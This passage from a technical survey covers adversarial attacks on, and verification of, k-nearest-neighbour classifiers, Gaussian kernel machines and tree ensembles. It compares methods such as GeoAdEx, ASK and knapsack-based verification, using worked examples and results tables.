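At k = 1, where the exact minimum is known, the approximate region search found it. The 2020 attack's average was 11% above the minimum, and the 2019 attack's was 39% above.

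For larger k, the 2020 gradient attack found smaller perturbations than the region search. At k = 5 its average was about 5% smaller, and it took 5 minutes instead of 44 hours. Searching fifty cells is enough at k = 1 because the closest adversarial cell usually belongs to a nearby example. At k = 5, fifty cells are a tiny share of the possible cells, and each programme also has more constraints. The region search is therefore a weak comparison at larger k, and nobody knows the exact minimum at k = 3 or k = 5 on this data. The attack's gap from that minimum could be smaller or larger than 11%.

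### GeoAdEx: searching outwards from the input

A region search does unnecessary work if it examines cells in a poor order. *Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams* (Sitawarin, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2020) presents GeoAdEx, an algorithm that starts from the cell containing the input and works outwards. It keeps a list of cell faces sorted by distance from the input.

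1. Measure the distance from the input to every face of its own cell, and add the faces to the list.
2. Remove the nearest face from the list and look at the cell behind it.
3. If that cell has a different label, stop. The distance to the face is the minimal distance.
4. Otherwise, add the new cell's faces to the list and return to step 2.

The search removes faces from the list in order of distance, so the first one with a different label behind it is the closest such face. If the search runs out of time, the distance to the last face removed is still a lower bound on the minimal distance, and the best adversarial example found so far gives an upper bound. Sitawarin and colleagues say that no earlier approach for k-NN offered both bounds, although Wang and colleagues had already computed both for k up to 9.

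GeoAdEx saves time by discarding any face that is further away than the best adversarial example found so far, so it starts by running the 2020 gradient attack to find an adversarial example quickly. Finding the faces of a cell is still slow. Neighbouring cells share all but one of their k examples, and Sitawarin and colleagues prove that the new example must be a neighbour, in the ordinary 1-NN diagram, of at least one of the current k. This rules out many candidates when there are few features, but with many features an example can have a very large number of neighbours.

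For k above 1 they therefore use an approximate version, which considers only the 20 or so stored examples closest to each of the current k. It can miss cells, so it no longer guarantees the smallest perturbation or provides the lower bound. The perturbations it returns still change the label, because it checks each face that leads to a different label against the full set of constraints.

### What the approximate search found

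Sitawarin and colleagues ran the exact version only at k = 1, and the approximate one at k = 3, 5 and 7 with a limit of 100 seconds per input. They used seven datasets with 2 to 54 features, far fewer than the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. The 2020 gradient attack was the best of the three competing attacks on every dataset and at every k. The table compares its average L2 distances with those of GeoAdEx.

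| Dataset | Gradient, k = 3 | GeoAdEx, k = 3 | Gradient, k = 7 | GeoAdEx, k = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 0.424 | 0.365 | 0.511 | 0.513 |
| Covtype | 0.193 | 0.145 | 0.253 | 0.215 |
| Diabetes | 0.106 | 0.079 | 0.126 | 0.120 |
| Fourclass | 0.108 | 0.107 | 0.113 | 0.111 |
| Gaussian | 0.044 | 0.043 | 0.046 | 0.043 |
| Letters | 0.113 | 0.109 | 0.113 | 0.115 |
| Fashion-MNIST, classes 0 and 6 | 0.155 | 0.151 | 0.166 | 0.169 |

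At k = 3, GeoAdEx found smaller perturbations than the gradient attack on all seven datasets, by about 25% on Covtype and Diabetes. On those two datasets, the gradient attack's average perturbation was at least a third larger than necessary.

At k = 7, the gradient attack found smaller perturbations than GeoAdEx on three datasets, but only by 0.5% to 2%, which is within the margin of error. GeoAdEx starts from a perturbation that the gradient attack found and never returns a larger one, so that starting run was presumably shorter or weaker than the separate run in the comparison. On inputs where GeoAdEx ran out of time before finding a smaller perturbation, it returned the one it started from.

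GeoAdEx did best where the classes overlap, because small cells with the other label then lie close to the input and a gradient attack can easily miss them. When given more time on Australian, Covtype and Diabetes, it found perturbations 10% to 20% smaller than those from the best other attack, while the other attacks hardly improved. With only about a second per input, at least one other attack was faster and better on Australian and Diabetes.

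The speed advantage of the gradient attack depends on the data. On Australian, which has 490 examples with 14 features, it took 654 seconds for 100 inputs without a graphics processor, and the approximate region search took 8. (The paper prints identical running times for k = 3, 5 and 7, so they are only a rough guide.)

### Nearest neighbours among a network's features

Several defences run k-NN on the features that a neural network computes instead of on pixels. Deep k-NN, which Papernot and McDaniel proposed in 2018, finds the k nearest training examples separately at each of several layers and adds up the votes. Its MNIST experiments used k = 75 and four layers, so each final label depended on 300 votes. Sitawarin and Wagner's version searches only the features of one late layer. Dubey and colleagues' defence averages the features of several layers, compresses them and runs one search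 on the result.

Region searches don't work on these defences because the network turns the cells' flat sides in feature space into curved surfaces in pixel space. A gradient attack only needs to measure distances between features instead of pixels and follow the gradient back through the network.

Sitawarin and Wagner tested Deep k-NN this way in 2019. An earlier attack by Papernot and McDaniel moves an image's first-layer features towards those of one example from another class, which is meant to shift the later layers' features too. With an L-infinity budget of 0.2 on MNIST, that attack left Deep k-NN with 88.9% accuracy, and the new one left it with 17.4%. The earlier attack is more restrictive than necessary because it is designed to match one particular example, when any large group of neighbours from the wrong class would be enough.

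The 2020 attack again lowered the apparent robustness of the k-NN defences. The table gives the average L2 norm of the perturbations over 100 correctly classified MNIST images per model. Each k-NN defence appears twice, once with features from an ordinary network and once with features from an adversarially trained one.

| Model | Accuracy | 2019 attack | 2020 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-NN on pixels, k = 5 | 96.7% | 3.319 | 2.187 |
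| Deep k-NN, ordinary | 98.8% | 1.993 | 1.754 |
| Deep k-NN, adversarially trained | 97.7% | 2.679 | 2.463 |
| Single-layer, ordinary | 99.1% | 2.096 | 1.518 |
| Single-layer, adversarially trained | 98.7% | 2.935 | 2.299 |
| Dubey and colleagues, ordinary | 98.4% | 2.006 | 1.261 |
| Dubey and colleagues, adversarially trained | 96.8% | 2.699 | 2.398 |

Without k-NN, the Carlini and Wagner attack needed an average perturbation of 1.397 on the ordinary network and 2.826 on the adversarially trained one. Under the old attack, the adversarially trained single-layer defence appeared to beat plain adversarial training, with an average of 2.935, and the attack failed on 3% of the images. Under the new attack, that defence's average fell to 2.299, and none of the defences beat plain adversarial training.

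The 2020 attack also changed the comparison with ordinary networks. Under the 2019 attack, all three defences with ordinary features seemed at least 40% more robust than the network alone. Under the 2020 attack, the single-layer defence was only 9% more robust than the network, and the defence by Dubey and colleagues was less robust. Dubey and colleagues had designed their defence for much larger image collections. Sitawarin and Wagner tested it only on MNIST and don't claim that it would fail on those larger collections.

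The conclusion about adversarial training would change only if the Carlini and Wagner attack had overestimated the adversarially trained network's robustness considerably more than the new attack overestimated the robustness of the defences.

### Credibility scores

Deep k-NN also returns a credibility score between 0 and 1. To compute it, the classifier counts the neighbours whose labels differ from the predicted one and compares this count with the counts for a held-out set of normal images. An input with unusually many such neighbours gets a low score, and the system can reject it as a likely adversarial example.

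An attack that seeks the smallest perturbation stops as soon as the label changes, when the vote is still close, so its adversarial examples tend to get low scores. In the 2019 experiment, most scored below 0.1. Rejecting every input below that threshold reduced accuracy on unmodified images from 98.8% to 91.2%, which is low for MNIST. The threshold still let through 28% of the adversarial examples at an L-infinity budget of 0.2 and 43% at a budget of 0.3, even though the attack did not optimize for a higher score.

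In 2020 Sitawarin and Wagner made the attack aim for a high score by accepting a perturbation only when nearly all the neighbours came from the target class. On Deep k-NN with ordinary features, this had a clear cost:

| Requirement | Average L2 size |
|---|---|
| Label changes | 1.754 |
| Label changes and credibility is at least 0.275 | 3.392 |
| Label changes and credibility is 1 | 4.032 |

The perturbations roughly doubled in size and became clearly visible, and the changed images contained recognisable parts of the target digit. Sitawarin and Wagner therefore think the score might be a good filter for L2 attacks on MNIST, but they warn that a better attack or a better choice of guide samples could show that it is not.

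### Other substitutes

An attack can also train its own substitute. In *AdvKNN*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained a network with one fully connected layer to reproduce the vote shares of a k-NN classifier, then attacked the network with the fast gradient sign method and its iterated version. Vote shares give the network more information than labels do, because two inputs with the same label, one decided by a 40-to-35 vote and the other unanimously, lie at very different distances from the boundary.

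On MNIST, the iterated sign attack cut the accuracy of Deep k-NN to 16.8% when aimed at the network's own output, and to 6.0% when it used this substitute. So even without the substitute, most adversarial examples for the network also fooled the nearest-neighbour vote on its features. On Fashion-MNIST, the substitute made the attack less effective against single-layer k-NN, leaving it with 7.5% accuracy, compared with 5.8% under the plain attack.

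Li and colleagues also found that their adversarial examples for Deep k-NN had an average credibility of 0.46, compared with 0.10 for the 2019 attack under L-infinity, even though their perturbations were smaller. In one of their tests, a credibility threshold of 0.5 would have rejected 71% of the adversarial examples, but also 48% of the normal images. This supports the credibility score less strongly than the 2020 result does, though Li and colleagues limited how much any pixel could change and did not look for the smallest L2 perturbation.

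*ASK* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) returned to a loss based on distances. For each class, the attack averages the distances to the closest few examples and converts the average into a score that falls exponentially with distance. It then lowers the correct class's share of the total score. This loss resembles the smoothed vote for 1-NN, but it averages over several neighbours per class.

On the number line, a substitute that compares the average distance to the two closest examples of each class changes its label at 1.5, where both averages are 1.5. The 3-NN classifier changes its label only at 1.75, because its vote depends on which examples are closest, not on their average distance. An attack that stopped at the substitute's boundary would therefore fail to change the 3-NN classifier's label.

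ASK uses a fixed L-infinity budget and sign steps, so it moves well past such a boundary if the budget allows. The table gives the accuracy of Deep k-NN on features of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, with k = 5 and a budget of 8/255. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Features from | ASK | AdvKNN | Sitawarin and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third block of layers | 35.1% | 58.9% | 60.7% |
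| Fourth block | 36.7% | 50.5% | 50.8% |
| Both | 41.0% | 54.1% | 54.9% |

The gaps of 13 to 26 points are large and repeat the pattern from MNIST, where much of the robustness measured with an older substitute disappeared with a better one. Among the images that resisted ASK, 87% had all 50 nearest neighbours in the correct class, compared with 23% of the images on which it succeeded.

Even so, k-NN may have added a little protection. At this budget, the same network without k-NN kept 31.7% accuracy under PGD, about 5 points less than k-NN on its fourth block kept under ASK. But the two figures come from different attacks, and an attack on a substitute can miss adversarial examples that an attack on the network's own output would find, so the difference may not reflect any added protection.

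ASK also works on pixels. With k = 5 on MNIST and a budget of 60/255 (about 0.24), it reduced accuracy from 95.5% to 70.5%. An exact solver that didn't enforce the pixel range found that 1-NN had about 73% accuracy at a budget of only 0.1. Without an exact result for k = 5, we can't tell whether using five neighbors makes the classifier much harder to fool than using one, or whether ASK missed many adversarial examples.

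*Deep Adversarially-Enhanced k-Nearest Neighbors* (2021) also finds that Deep k-NN on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network has poor robustness, and that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy gets worse in deeper layers. It combines k-NN with adversarial training, which reportedly improved robustness by 68% on MNIST and 50% on CIFAR-10 but reduced ordinary accuracy by 0.9% and 13%. Those tests used PGD, and the results from ASK suggest that an attack designed for nearest neighbours could reduce the improvement.

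### Little new work since 2022

Few papers from 2022 to 2026 attack k-NN with k above 1 or verify it against changes to the input. In 2024, Fassina, Ranzato and Zanella published a verifier based on abstract interpretation, which encloses all possible results in a simpler set. *Finite and Dynamic Stability Horizons for Nearest-Neighbor Future Structures* (2026) cites it alongside a 2022 paper by Fan and Koutris on certified robustness for nearest-neighbour classifiers with uncertain data.

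Some of the closest recent work is on explanations, because a counterfactual explanation, the smallest change to an input that would have changed the decision, is a minimal perturbation. Barceló and colleagues note that Magagnini and colleagues described an algorithm much like theirs in 2025 but didn't analyse its running time. The experiments by Barceló and colleagues used only k = 1, so they don't show how large a k the method could handle in practice.

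*Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* (2023) tests whether a prediction would stay the same if an attacker had tampered with up to a given number of stored examples. It can sometimes prove this by counting votes. For example, if the three nearest examples all have the same label, a 1-NN classifier will still predict that label after any two of them are removed. Such a proof covers only changes to the stored examples, so it doesn't show how far an attacker must move the input to change the prediction.

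*Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning* (2026) proves a lower bound for changes to the input that holds for any k. For ordinary Euclidean distance, a perturbation smaller than half the gap between the k-th and (k + 1)-th nearest distances cannot change which k examples are nearest, so the label stays the same. On the number line with k = 3, these distances are 2 and 4, so the bound is 1, while the true minimum is 1.75. With thousands of stored examples, the two distances are often almost equal, so the bound is close to zero even if all nearby examples have the same label and the decision boundary is far away.

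## Kernel machines and tree ensembles

A kernel machine resembles the smoothed vote that attackers use as a substitute for 1-NN. Each stored example contributes to the score with a weight that falls with distance, multiplied by a coefficient learned in training. The kernel machine's score is smooth, so an attack can follow the classifier's own gradient. A decision tree has no gradient to follow, but its minimal perturbation is easy to compute.

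### How a Gaussian kernel's gradient fades

With two classes, a Gaussian kernel machine computes

f(x) = b + the sum over stored examples of a_i · exp(−γ‖x − x_i‖²).

The coefficient a_i is positive for examples of one class and negative for the other. A larger value of the constant γ makes the kernel narrower. In a support vector machine (SVM), the best-known kernel machine, many coefficients are zero.

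The exponent −γ‖x − x_i‖² has the gradient −2γ(x − x_i), so by the chain rule

∇f(x) = −2γ · the sum of a_i · exp(−γ‖x − x_i‖²) · (x − x_i).

An example at distance r with a coefficient of 1 therefore contributes a vector of length 2γr · exp(−γr²). This length is zero at r = 0, peaks at r = 1/√(2γ), and then falls rapidly toward zero.

| Distance r | γ = 1 | γ = 10 | γ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
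| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.0009 | 7 × 10⁻⁴² |
| 2 | 0.073 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁷² |

Single-precision arithmetic rounds the last value to zero, so PGD has no gradient to follow. A tiny gradient that isn't rounded to zero need not stop PGD, because the size of a sign step doesn't depend on the gradient's length. But the gradient's direction can be wrong. Far from the stored examples, almost all of the gradient comes from the nearest one, and if that example belongs to the input's own class, descent moves the input away from it.

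In an example with one feature and no box constraint, the input is at 0, an example of its own class is at 0.5 and an example of the rival class is at 1. With coefficients of 1 and −1 and b = 0, the boundary is at 0.75 for every γ, so the minimal distance is always 0.75. At γ = 0.5, the score's slope at the input is −0.17, so descent moves right and crosses the boundary. At γ = 1, the slope is +0.04, so descent moves left, where the score approaches zero but never changes sign.

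Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, derive the value of γ at which the slope changes sign, which is about 0.92 here. They also trained two SVMs, with γ = 100 and γ = 10,000, on a two-feature toy dataset. Both classified every test point correctly. Gradient descent moved two chosen points across the first model's boundary, but on the second model the same points moved away from the boundary or needed far more steps.

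Han and Rubinstein gave the attack 30 steps on handwritten digits and spam emails, and found that a small decrease in γ, which widens the kernel, could sharply raise its success rate. They conclude that a suitably narrow kernel makes an SVM more robust to gradient descent without making it less accurate. This conclusion applies only to that attack, which can start to fail while the minimal distance stays the same, as the one-feature example shows. For problems with several classes, they propose following the gradient of the ratio between two class scores instead, which they report can work better.

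### The 2013 attack and its density term

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) uses gradient descent to attack linear classifiers, kernel SVMs and neural networks. To make a malicious file pass as harmless, the attack minimises the classifier's score within a fixed distance of the original file, projecting back whenever a step goes too far.

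The attack uses its perturbation budget to lower the score as far as it can, rather than looking for the smallest perturbation, because a file that only just crosses the boundary is easy to stop by moving the detection threshold slightly.

The attack can also subtract a density term from the score:

(λ/n) · the sum over n known harmless examples of k((x − x_i)/h).

Here k is a kernel, h sets its width and λ sets the weight of the density term, which pulls the search towards regions where harmless examples are common. Biggio and colleagues give two reasons for including this term. First, descent on the score alone can end in a flat region far from all the training data without changing the label. Second, training does little to constrain the score in such regions, so if the attacker has only a copy of the classifier, the copy and the original may disagree there.

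It fixes the one-feature example. With γ = 1, h = 1 and λ = 0.1, and the rival at 1 as the only harmless example, the slope at the input changes from +0.04 to −0.03. Descent then moves right and crosses the boundary at 0.75.

The main experiment used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files. The features were counts of about 100 keywords, and the attacker could add keywords but not remove any, so the L1 distance was the number of additions. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade a linear SVM. The attack kept adding the keyword with the highest weight until its count reached the cap of 100, as the L1 rule for linear classifiers predicts.

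SVMs with a Gaussian kernel resisted the attack better, and neural networks seemed much more robust still. Adding the density term made the attack significantly more effective against a Gaussian SVM with γ = 1, and the improvement was even clearer against the networks. Much of the networks' apparent robustness came from a failure of the attack. Biggio and colleagues explain that the networks' scores were nearly flat away from the boundary, so gradient descent without the density term could not start on many files.

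The term made the attack worse on linear SVMs, where the gradient alone already gives the right direction and deviating from it uses up additions. The term can help an attack cause errors more often, but usually with a larger perturbation than necessary.

### The 2026 comparison with neural networks

Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) ask in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* whether kernel machines are naturally harder to fool than neural networks. They trained SVMs, kernel ridge regression (which minimises squared error) and kernel logistic regression, each with a Gaussian kernel and with a Laplacian kernel, which decays exponentially with the distance between two points instead of its square. They used three tabular datasets and five image datasets: FashionMNIST, KMNIST (classical Japanese characters), QMNIST (a variant of MNIST), SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10.

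On images, they ran both 100-step PGD and APGD with cross-entropy loss, and reported the lower of the two accuracies. As a check, they also ran SPSA, the gradient-estimating attack that Uesato and colleagues recommended. The table gives percentage accuracy on FashionMNIST. LeNet is a small convolutional network and WideResNet is a much larger one, and neither had adversarial training.

| Classifier | Unmodified | PGD, 8/255 | SPSA, 8/255 |
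|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 93.6 | 0.0 | – |
| LeNet | 90.5 | 26.9 | – |
| Gaussian SVM | 89.6 | 50.7 | 77.3 |
| Laplacian ridge regression | 90.3 | 66.3 | 78.6 |
| Laplacian SVM | 90.0 | 69.1 | 82.9 |
| Gaussian logistic regression | 87.0 | 72.3 | 78.5 |
| Laplacian logistic regression | 88.2 | 73.0 | 77.9 |

The gaps are large, and on KMNIST one kernel machine beat even adversarially trained networks. At a budget of 40/255, Gaussian logistic regression kept 73.4% accuracy, while an adversarially trained LeNet kept 28.0%. But that LeNet had trained against perturbations of at most 16/255, less than half the test budget.

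The kernel machines did not have this advantage on every dataset. On CIFAR-10, LeNet did about as well as they did under L2 and better under L-infinity. On Adult, one of the tabular datasets, a fully connected network was clearly more robust.

A better attack could also narrow the gap, because the 66.3% for Laplacian ridge regression is only an upper limit on its robust accuracy.

Yadav and colleagues tested for gradient masking by comparing PGD with SPSA. SPSA was weaker on all the kernel machines in the table, and they take this as evidence that PGD's gradients were sound. The comparison also exposed one faulty model, a fast approximation of the Laplacian kernel built from random features. On KMNIST at 8/255, that model kept 84.6% accuracy under PGD but only 30.1% under SPSA.

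But SPSA is a poor test for faded gradients. It changes each pixel by between 0.0001 and 0.001 and compares the two losses, so it detects no difference in a flat region either. It was also a weak attack here, with only 16 or 32 random directions per estimate. On QMNIST at 40/255, Laplacian ridge regression kept 79.3% accuracy under SPSA but 30.9% under PGD.

PGD works on some of these classifiers. On FashionMNIST, it reduced the Gaussian SVM's accuracy to 0.01% at 40/255. Laplacian logistic regression is harder to judge, because it still had 26.0% accuracy at 55/255, the largest budget tested. Running PGD with no limit on the perturbation would help show whether the attack was stuck.

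Yadav and colleagues found that narrower Laplacian kernels generally gave higher robust accuracy, but they measured this only with PGD. Vanishing gradients could have produced the same result by making PGD fail, even if the minimal distance didn't change. An attack that uses only labels, such as the Boundary Attack, would help show whether that distance increased.

They also estimated distances for individual images, using 388 from FashionMNIST, 423 from KMNIST and 479 from QMNIST. For each image and classifier, they used bisection to find the smallest L-infinity budget at which the attack succeeded. They divided the distance for logistic regression by the distance for each other model. For the median image, logistic regression had a larger distance than the adversarially trained networks on all three datasets, and nearly twice as large on KMNIST.

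Each estimate is an upper bound on a minimal distance, so the ratio of two estimates can be higher or lower than the true ratio. If the attack finds 0.10 for the kernel machine and 0.05 for the network, the true distances could both be 0.05. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that attacks tuned for networks may overestimate the robustness of kernel machines. They think this is unlikely because kernel machines should have smooth losses, but descent fails on the one-feature example even though that example is smooth.

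Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem gives a lower bound on the minimal perturbation for smooth kernels. Each stored example adds at most |a_i| · √(2γ/e) to the length of a Gaussian machine's gradient, where e is about 2.718. No L2 perturbation smaller than the score divided by the sum of these terms can change the label. In the one-feature example with γ = 1, this bound is 0.41/1.72, or about 0.24, while the true minimum is 0.75. With thousands of stored examples, the sum can be so large that the bound is nearly useless. The study gives no lower bounds, so it shows that these attacks need larger perturbations on many kernel machines, but not that the minimal perturbations are larger.

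### One tree: measure the distance to every leaf

A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input, each comparing one feature with a threshold, until the input reaches a leaf that holds a label. The inputs that reach a given leaf form a box, because each test limits one feature to one side of a threshold. The output is constant inside each box, so its gradient is zero everywhere except at the thresholds, where it is undefined.

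The boxes make the exact answer easy to find. For each leaf with a different label, the attack moves every feature that lies outside the leaf's interval to the nearest end of that interval and leaves the others alone. This is the smallest move into that box under every norm at once, because no feature's move affects another's. The smallest result over all such leaves is the minimal distance. (This is Yang and colleagues' region-based attack in its simplest case.)

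Consider a tree with two features, u and v, and an input at (0.5, 0.5) with the label "cat".

1. If u is above 0.9, the label is "dog".
2. Otherwise, if u is above 0.25, the label is "cat".
3. Otherwise, the label is "dog" if v is at most 0.25, and "cat" if it is higher.

Two leaves say "dog":

| Leaf | Smallest move | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u above 0.9 | (0.4, 0) | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
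| u and v at most 0.25 | (−0.25, −0.25) | 2 | 0.5 | 0.354 | 0.25 |

The first leaf is nearest under L0 and L1, and the second is nearest under L2 and L-infinity. Entering the first leaf requires a perturbation slightly larger than 0.4, because u must exceed the threshold. Restricting the features to a valid range only removes the parts of the boxes outside that range.

Computing all the distances separately takes time proportional to the number of nodes times the number of features. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) removes the dependence on the number of features by updating the distance on the way down the tree, since each split changes the interval of only one feature.

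### Why many trees are hard

A random forest combines the votes of many trees, and a boosted ensemble adds numerical scores from its leaves. An attack on either must choose one leaf in every tree, and the boxes of those leaves must overlap. An ensemble of 100 trees with eight leaves each has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of leaves.

Calzavara and colleagues credit Kantchelian and colleagues (2016) with the first proof that deciding whether an attack exists within a given distance is NP-complete for tree ensembles. Logical formulas can be encoded more simply in tree ensembles than in ReLU networks. Each feature again stands for a variable and starts at 0.5, and values above 0.5 mean true. Each tree checks one clause and outputs 1 if the clause is true, and the label changes only when every tree outputs 1. Unless the formula is already true when every variable is false, a small perturbation can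 change the label exactly when the formula can be made true.

A mixed-integer solver can still find the exact minimum if it has enough time. The model has a yes-or-no variable for each threshold and each leaf. Suppose a feature starts at 0.7 and the ensemble compares it with 0.6 and 0.3. Let q be 1 if the new value is at most 0.6, and p be 1 if it is at most 0.3. Three kinds of constraint describe the ensemble:

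- p ≤ q, because a value of at most 0.3 is also at most 0.6.
- Exactly one leaf variable per tree equals 1, and only if the answers along its path agree with p, q and the other threshold variables.
- The scores or votes of the chosen leaves produce a different label.

The feature contributes 0.1q + 0.3p to the L1 distance and 0.01q + 0.15p to the squared L2 distance. Both expressions are linear, the second because only a few values of the feature can matter. The solver then proceeds as it does for ReLU networks. Calzavara and colleagues say that exact verifiers are reasonably fast in many cases but sometimes run out of time or memory, especially on large ensembles.

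In 2020, Zhang and colleagues proposed a heuristic that searches the leaf combinations directly. In its simplest form, it starts from any adversarial example, changes the leaf of one tree at a time, and keeps a change if the label is still wrong and the overlap of the leaves' boxes is closer to the input. Each step is quick, but the search can stop before it finds the smallest perturbation.

In an ensemble of three voting trees, for example, each tree splits once on a different feature. Fooling the trees requires changing their features by 0.6, 0.2 and 0.3 respectively, and the attack needs two wrong votes. If the search starts with the first and second trees fooled, the L1 distance is 0.8. Restoring either tree's vote brings back the correct label, and fooling the third tree as well raises the distance to 1.1, so the search stops, even though fooling only the second and third trees would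 take 0.5.

### Ensembles built for exact verification

In the example with three voting trees, the minimum is easy to find because the trees use different features, so the perturbations that fool them never conflict. Perturbations can conflict when trees share a feature. Suppose the input has u = 0.5, one tree errs when u is at most 0.4, and another errs when u is above 0.6. An attack with a budget of 0.2 can fool either tree, but not both at once.

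Calzavara and colleagues rule out such conflicts with a condition they call large spread. If the budget is k, any two thresholds on the same feature in different trees must be more than 2k apart. A perturbation within the budget then can't move a feature's value across thresholds in two different trees, so attacks on different trees change different features and can be added together.

For an ensemble of m voting trees, with m odd, the exact check has three steps:

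1. Find the minimal distance for each tree separately.
2. Take the (m + 1)/2 smallest distances, just enough for a majority.
3. Combine them and compare the result with k.

L0 and L1 distances add up, L2 distances combine as the square root of the sum of squares, and L-infinity takes the largest. Distances of 0.2 and 0.3 combine to 0.5 under L1, 0.361 under L2 and 0.3 under L-infinity. If the combined distance is below half the smallest gap between thresholds, it is the exact minimal distance. The running time is nearly proportional to the number of nodes.

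The condition restricts what the trees can learn. With features between 0 and 1 and a budget of 0.1, thresholds in different trees must be more than 0.2 apart, so at most five trees can use the same feature. At a budget of 0.3, only two can. Under L0, trees can't share any features, because the L0 distance between two different thresholds is only 1.

In preliminary tests, any two trees in an ordinary forest violated the condition, because the trees kept reusing the same important features and thresholds. Calzavara and colleagues therefore train more trees than they need, pick those that conflict least, and shift thresholds that are still too close. On four datasets, including MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, verification took seconds on ordinary hardware. The new ensembles were more robust than traditional ones but less accurate on unmodified inputs, a loss the researchers call acceptable.

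### Boosted trees and the choice of norm

Leaves in a boosted ensemble differ in how much they change the total score as well as in their distance from the input. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) shows that, as a result, large spread is enough for fast verification only under L-infinity. Changes to different features don't add up under that norm, so an attack can take the best reachable leaf in every tree. The check takes time proportional to the number of nodes.

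Under L0, L1 and L2, the trees share one budget. Suppose the budget is 2 under L1, one tree requires a move of 2 to change the score by 0.5, and two others each require a move of 1 to change it by 0.4. Taking the largest change first uses the whole budget and gains 0.5, while the other two trees together gain 0.8. Choosing which trees to change is the knapsack problem, in which one packs the most valuable items within a weight limit.

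The problem stays NP-hard under these norms even with large spread. The proof for L1 encodes subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up to a target. For the numbers 3, 5 and 6 and a target of 8, each number gets a tree with one threshold on its own feature. Every feature starts at 0.25. Moving the three features by 2.75, 4.75 and 5.75 crosses their thresholds and adds 3, 5 and 6 to the score, respectively. The label changes at a score of 8, and the attack has a budget of 8 for the total movement. Crossing the first two thresholds takes 7.5 and gives a score of exactly 8, so the attack succeeds. Crossing the first and third would give a score of 9 but take 8.5, which exceeds the budget. An attack within the budget exists only if some of the numbers add up to exactly 8.

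Calzavara and colleagues solve the knapsack problem with a table that records the largest score change for each budget. This is practical under L0, where the budget is a small whole number. For L1 and L2, they convert distances to whole numbers by multiplying them by a power of 10. If that makes the table too large, they round distances down and the budget up. The rounded check may report a robust input as vulnerable, but it never misses an attack.

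To train such ensembles, they changed LightGBM, a widely used boosting library, so that each new tree avoids thresholds too close to those of earlier trees. The library can eventually run out of permitted thresholds and stop adding trees, but they report that this did not harm accuracy in their experiments and that the ensembles were accurate enough for practical use. Verifying these ensembles was up to 100 times as fast as verifying ordinary boosted ensembles with existing verifiers.
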